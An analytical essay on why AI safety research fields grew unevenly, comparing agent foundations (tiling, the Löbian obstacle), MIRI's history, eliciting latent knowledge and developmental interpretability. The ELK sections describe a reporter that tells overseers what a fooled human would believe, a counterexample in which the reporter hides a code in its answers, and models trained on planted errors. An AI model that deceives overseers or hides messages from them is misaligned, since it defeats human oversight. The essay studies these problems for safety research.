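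The 2025 list of safety organisations shows about 8 full-time staff at active agent foundations groups (five at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal) and 122 at interpretability groups. Of the papers at three machine-learning conferences since 2019, 27 were on agent foundations and 657 on interpretability. Both comparisons probably exaggerate the gap, because the staff list leaves out people who work independently, and theorists rarely submit this kind of work to those conferences. ELK isn't counted separately, but the list shows four people at the organisation that posed the problem.

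### Can an agent trust its successor?

One of the main problems in agent foundations concerns an AI that builds a similar or slightly better version of itself, which then does the same. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* says researchers call this "tiling" and ask how the first agent can trust all the later ones to keep its goals.

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, using a fixed set of axioms and rules T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will face situations that the first agent can't foresee, so the first agent needs a general guarantee for every action a:

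if T proves "a is safe", then a is safe

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out. Under the theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if it also proves φ itself. The agent can therefore have the guarantee only for actions it can already prove safe, so the guarantee is useless for unforeseen ones. If T proved the guarantee for every statement, it would also prove 0 = 1. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

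A stronger system partly solves this problem. Let T₁ be T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, and build T₂ from T₁ and T₃ from T₂ in the same way. An agent that uses T₁ can trust a successor that uses T, but the successor's system is weaker than its parent's. An agent that starts with T₃ can have descendants that use T₂, T₁ and T, but the last of these has none of the added axioms left.

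*Working through a small tiling result* revisited the problem in 2025 with an agent that proves only that a safety proof will exist when the time comes, rather than proving safety directly. The author expects the approach to be brittle and credits the idea to someone who suggested it 13 years earlier. Written ideas in this field can stay useful for a long time, but the delay also suggests that few people were looking for ideas to develop.

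Researchers can check a proof, but they can't run an experiment to find out whether it addresses the right problem. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post about tiling, accepted that the Löbian obstacle matters for an AI that improves itself all the way to superintelligence, but preferred to assume that some part of the learning algorithm stays fixed, because useful results might then be easier to prove. Two researchers who disagree about this assumption could both produce correct proofs without resolving their disagreement.

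### MIRI's program and what followed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, was the main home of agent foundations. According to its strategy update (MIRI, 2024), it began in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI and turned to making such AI safe around 2003. It focused on agent foundations from 2013, but in 2017 it moved its main effort to new, more engineering-heavy projects. In December 2020 it concluded that these newer projects had largely failed, but it continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale.

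In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its top priorities. Its leaders doubted that technical research would succeed in time. In a poll that autumn, which most of its researchers answered, the median forecast put artificial general intelligence nine years away. The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results soon enough. It praised the team's work and said it had considered keeping the team as a separately funded group. A funder who expected to have fifty years might have kept supporting the team on the same results.

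Abram Demski, who lost his job in the change, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that discussions about the team's future, and later grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. He opened an account for small donations and planned to continue working on tiling, which he sees as part of a broader question about when one intelligence can trust another that it can't predict in detail. The answer would also bear on when people can trust an AI.

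Demski also thought that secrecy had slowed MIRI's research significantly, because secret work lacks the feedback that public work gets. Some of his colleagues disagreed. If he is right, MIRI missed some of the benefit that mechanistic interpretability got from its public threads, where outsiders replicated results within weeks.

Work on agent foundations has continued. Dovetail runs a fellowship in the field, and Iliad invited applications for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in its series. The topics included decision theory, causality and logical induction (a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements). Iliad planned for about 35 attendees, while the mechanistic interpretability workshop at NeurIPS 2025 drew more than 600.

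In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, three researchers considered how to strengthen the field. Matt MacDermott thought the problem might be tractable because so few person-hours had gone into it. But he knew of no introduction that made a common-sense case for the research and looked respectable enough for an academic to base a project on. He proposed a "Reverse MATS", in which junior people who know the alignment literature would assist senior researchers from fields such as information theory. The senior researchers would bring the mathematics, and their assistants would point out known mistakes, such as assuming that a trained model's goal must match its training signal.

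Nora Ammann doubted that junior assistants should be the core of such a program. She put more weight on workshops, retreats and peer networks that show outside experts how their knowledge applies. She had also seen people become absorbed in puzzles about agency that had no clear connection to AI risk. Newcomers to interpretability can at least check an idea against a trained network, while those in agent foundations depend much more on experienced researchers to tell them whether a question matters.

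### The diamond and the camera

ELK came from a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theoretical research organisation. The report explains the problem with an example in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible action. A thief could block the camera with a screen showing a picture of the diamond. The predictor might represent the theft internally, but the video it forecasts would look normal.

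ARC's plan was to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the answers for training. Two very different reporters could learn to give them:

- A direct translator finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and reports it.
- A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that.

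| What happens | What the camera shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a screen | The diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

Training on the first two cases can't distinguish the reporters, because both answer correctly. Adding the third favors the human simulator, because the person is fooled and marks the honest answer as a mistake. If the human simulator is also the simpler and faster program, ordinary training may well produce it.

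ARC wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case. It tested each proposal by looking for a counterexample, a plausible way the predictor could work that would still let training produce a dishonest reporter. The test is demanding but needs no computing power, so anyone could attempt the problem with pen and paper.

### What the prize bought

In January and February 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for proposals for eliciting latent knowledge. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people submitted 30 proposals in the first round, and eight people shared $70,000. ARC received 197 proposals in all and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

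ARC gave a prize to any proposal that it thought dealt with all the counterexamples listed so far. It then described a new counterexample that defeated the proposal, so winning a prize didn't mean that someone had solved the problem.

One group of proposals started from a thief who puts the screen up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera misses it. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe. Perhaps training could penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's activations barely change.

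ARC replied that the activations might not change smoothly with the world. A predictor could store its knowledge as something like sentences, and inserting "not" into a sentence is a small edit that reverses its meaning. An honest reporter's answers would then also change abruptly. Other proposals had similar problems.

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
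| Reward answers that vary more | Scenes that look identical can differ in reality | The reporter uses the activations as random numbers to pick a story that fits the video |
| Reward answers that help another AI | Honest answers contain compact, useful information | The reporter hides a code in answers that nobody can check |
| Penalise reporters that are easy to turn into predictors of human behaviour | A human simulator contains a model of a person | A scrambled simulator that is useless for anything else |
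| Limit how many activations the reporter reads | An honest reporter doesn't need to work out the video | Predicting a person's belief sometimes takes fewer activations than finding the truth |

ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that it hadn't seen before. But most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, and the proposals converged more than it had expected. Many people working at the same time duplicated much of each other's work, so λ in the idea production function was probably well below 1.

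The eliciting latent knowledge contest is weak evidence of what its entrants could have done with more time, because they had only weeks and all started from the same report. The $274,000 in prizes would have covered the stipends and computing budgets of about ten MATS fellows in summer 2026. Ten people with mentors would have produced far fewer first ideas, but they could have kept working after the first counterexample.

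### Stalled or absorbed?

ARC itself moved towards more general theory. In late 2022 it published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, an open problem it described as central to its approach to ELK. The presumption is a common way to estimate something without proving it. Suppose two signals inside a network are each on for half of all inputs. With no other information, a reasonable estimate is that both are on at once for a quarter of inputs. If one signal turns out to be a copy of the other, the estimate rises to a half. ARC wanted general rules for making and revising such estimates, since complete proofs about a large network are usually infeasible.

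In the vault example, such rules could help explain why the predictor normally forecasts a visible diamond. If it forecast a visible diamond for some other reason, such as a screen, the usual explanation would no longer account for the forecast, and that could raise an alarm. This is a promising way to restate the problem, but it requires new mathematics before a newcomer can test anything.

Other researchers took up a part of ELK that they could test on existing language models. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which looked for truth in a model's activations without using human answers. Their probe gives one probability, p, to a statement and another, q, to its negation. Training minimises

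(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when at least one of them is zero. A probe that tracks the truth makes both terms zero, but so does a probe that tracks what a person would believe. For the theft behind the screen, the second probe would give "the diamond is there" a probability of 1 and "the diamond is not there" a probability of 0. The method removes the need for fallible labels, but it can't by itself distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator.

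Alex Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI later built a testbed for ELK. They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then checked whether probes could still recover the right answer from the activations. A student can run this kind of experiment and get a score. But it leaves out the hardest part of ELK, because the researchers know the right answers and planted the errors themselves.

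Interpretability therefore absorbed the testable part of ELK, while a few theorists kept working on the worst-case problem. Smith and colleagues found that probes can work very well on harmful requests, but people had been able to label those training examples correctly. ELK is about cases where people can't, and nobody seems to have a general solution.

If a researcher reads the ELK report, trains a probe and publishes the result as interpretability, the paper counts toward interpretability when the topics' sizes are compared, even though research on eliciting latent knowledge helped produce it.

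### An attempt to repeat the growth

Developmental interpretability is the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. It is a useful comparison because its founders set out to build a field, using many of the same means as mechanistic interpretability. The new research organisation Timaeus (2023) announced conferences, retreats and hackathons, and had just hired research assistants.

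Its work relies on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, and especially on a number called the local learning coefficient, λ (unrelated to the λ for research labour). This number describes how many weight settings near a trained network's own keep the loss within ε of its minimum. For small ε, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly as ε^λ. With one weight w and a loss of w², the acceptable range is 2ε^(1/2) wide, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, it is 2ε^(1/4) wide, so λ is 1/4. The w⁴ loss is flatter near its minimum, so the weight needs less precision, and the solution counts as simpler under the theory.

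For a solution with average loss L on n training examples, the theory favours whichever solution has the lower value of

nL + λ ln n

Suppose a general method has a λ of 10, while memorising has a λ of 60 but an average loss 0.01 lower. The general method is favoured up to about 55,000 examples, and beyond that memorising is favoured because its lower loss outweighs its extra complexity. Timaeus, describing its work in 2024, used this kind of competition to explain why some small transformers learned a general solution to a prediction task and later replaced it with one specialised to their training tasks.

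When it began, Timaeus didn't know whether anyone could estimate such quantities in large enough models, or whether the theory's predictions would hold in realistic ones. Timaeus reported that by early 2025 it had tested the theory's predictions in small transformers, including predictions about how attention heads come to specialise, and had extended its methods to models with billions of parameters. It also reported that a few hundred samples were often enough for a consistent estimate. It said the results did not yet establish any benefit for safety. It was working with the UK's AI Security Institute on two applications.

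Timaeus grew from four people and $145,000 in October 2023 to eight people and about $2.5 million for 2025. Money was tight during this period. At one point Timaeus asked donors to extend its reserves from six months to about a year, and it later reported raising less than the full amount. It was still growing in January 2026, when it advertised for research engineers and scientists. *Developmental Interpretability*, the research community's website, lists three new papers from that month.

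So far this is a successful small organisation with academic partners. Mechanistic interpretability was also tiny at the same age, and its steep rise in papers came years later, so it would be unfair to call this a failure to repeat that growth.

The attempt was also tied to mechanistic interpretability. Timaeus studied induction heads and other structures that circuits researchers had already described. Jesse Hoogland, one of its founders, and Daniel Murfet of the University of Melbourne helped write the list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability by Sharkey and colleagues. The 2025 staff list includes Timaeus under interpretability, so its eight people are part of the 122.

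### The four cases side by side

| | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations | ELK | Developmental interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap experiments | Many, on small models | Few; mostly proofs | Probes are cheap, but don't test the worst case | Many, on small models |
| Divisible problems | Many combinations of models, tasks and methods | Many topics, but hard for beginners to choose between | Contest entries converged on a few ideas | Different stages, model parts and datasets |
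| Agreed signs of success | Partly: an edit changes the output as predicted | Proofs, but not on which definitions matter | Surviving every known counterexample | Measurements that match the theory |
| Shared tools | Software, trained dictionaries, benchmarks | Theorems and definitions | A report and a list of counterexamples | Estimation methods, plus the older field's findings |
| Mentors | Many, through MATS and companies | Few | Mostly ARC's staff | Timaeus and its academic partners |
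| Where people publish | Forums, then the main conferences | Mostly forums and small meetings | Forums, with probe papers elsewhere | Machine-learning conferences and forums |
| Jobs and funding | 122 staff at ten organisations | About 8 staff | 4 staff at ARC | 8 staff and $2.5 million for 2025 |

The first row shows the clearest difference between the two kinds of interpretability and the two kinds of theory. Experiments that need few resources also help with several other rows, because they give beginners a project, let them find their mistakes without using a mentor's time, and produce results that a conference reviewer can judge. The rows on mentors and jobs are harder to interpret, because a field that grows for any reason will end up with more of both.

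### Did theory lack support, or the means to use it?

A shortage of money at the right moment is one possible explanation. MIRI's team lost its institutional home in 2024, the year the number of interpretability papers doubled. Funding had been thin before. One earlier MIRI fundraiser collected $589,248 from 251 donors, $160,000 short of its goal, though later donations made up the difference. Even small sums could be hard to find. *Steve Petersen seeking funding* describes the case of a philosopher with a theory of abstraction who needed $12,000 a semester to free up time from teaching.

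Support alone can't explain the difference, though, because agent foundations had a dedicated institute for 11 years, starting well before the circuits work. Early funding achieved more in interpretability, where Anthropic's researchers developed methods that outsiders could apply to other models, while part of MIRI's work stayed secret. A fairer version of the argument is that theory never got the kind of support that builds a field, such as public write-ups, introductory courses and jobs for people who finish them. No one has tried to provide that support for agent foundations on anything like the scale of MATS.

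Even good support may have limited effect if a problem can't be divided among many people. A hundred researchers can each study a different circuit, but a hundred people looking for the right definition of an agent may all need the same missing idea. The ELK contest fits this explanation, since most entrants proposed ideas ARC had already considered. The variety of topics at the Iliad conference counts against it, at least for agent foundations. MacDermott wanted many people with different expertise to try the problem, in the hope that a small fraction would discover something fundamental. That would be a good bet only if their approaches differed, rather than converging as the contest entries did.

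For some purposes, a small field may be enough. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, the third participant in that discussion, argued that much scientific progress comes from small groups that build up very specific knowledge over many years. Outsiders often can't understand what such a group has achieved until it solves the whole problem. A theorem that solved the successor problem would be just as useful however many people had worked on it. He admitted that some groups that seem just as expert are on the wrong track. A field's small size therefore doesn't show whether it is succeeding or failing, and a funder still has to judge the work itself.

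The explanation least flattering to interpretability is that newcomers went where results came easily. Someone who needs to publish within a year has good reason to train a sparse autoencoder rather than work on the Löbian obstacle, even if the autoencoder turns out to be less useful than a simple probe. Easy results still have some value, since most of the practical work on ELK was also done with probes that were easy to train.

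If researchers attract more researchers, a field that is only modestly easier to work in could grow much larger than another. The difference in size wouldn't show which problem was more important, or how much one more person would have added to either.

Four cases are too few to settle which of these explanations is right. The table compares seven conditions, which would allow 128 combinations even if each were only a yes or no. Mechanistic interpretability also gained cheap experiments, shared software and academic venues together, so its history alone can't show whether it would have grown with only two of them. And the cases were chosen after the outcome was known, which makes it easy to notice conditions that fit and overlook others.

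A larger comparison would start with a list of topics drawn up before any of them had grown. It could include AI control, which is research on preventing a model from doing harm even if it can't be trusted. Researchers can run AI control experiments on existing models, yet the conference data contain only 9 papers on the topic. Perhaps easy experiments aren't enough, or perhaps the topic was too new and its papers ended up under other headings. Someone could score 50 topics each year on how long a first project takes, how many mentors there are and how much money is available, then check which scores rose before the topics grew and which rose after.
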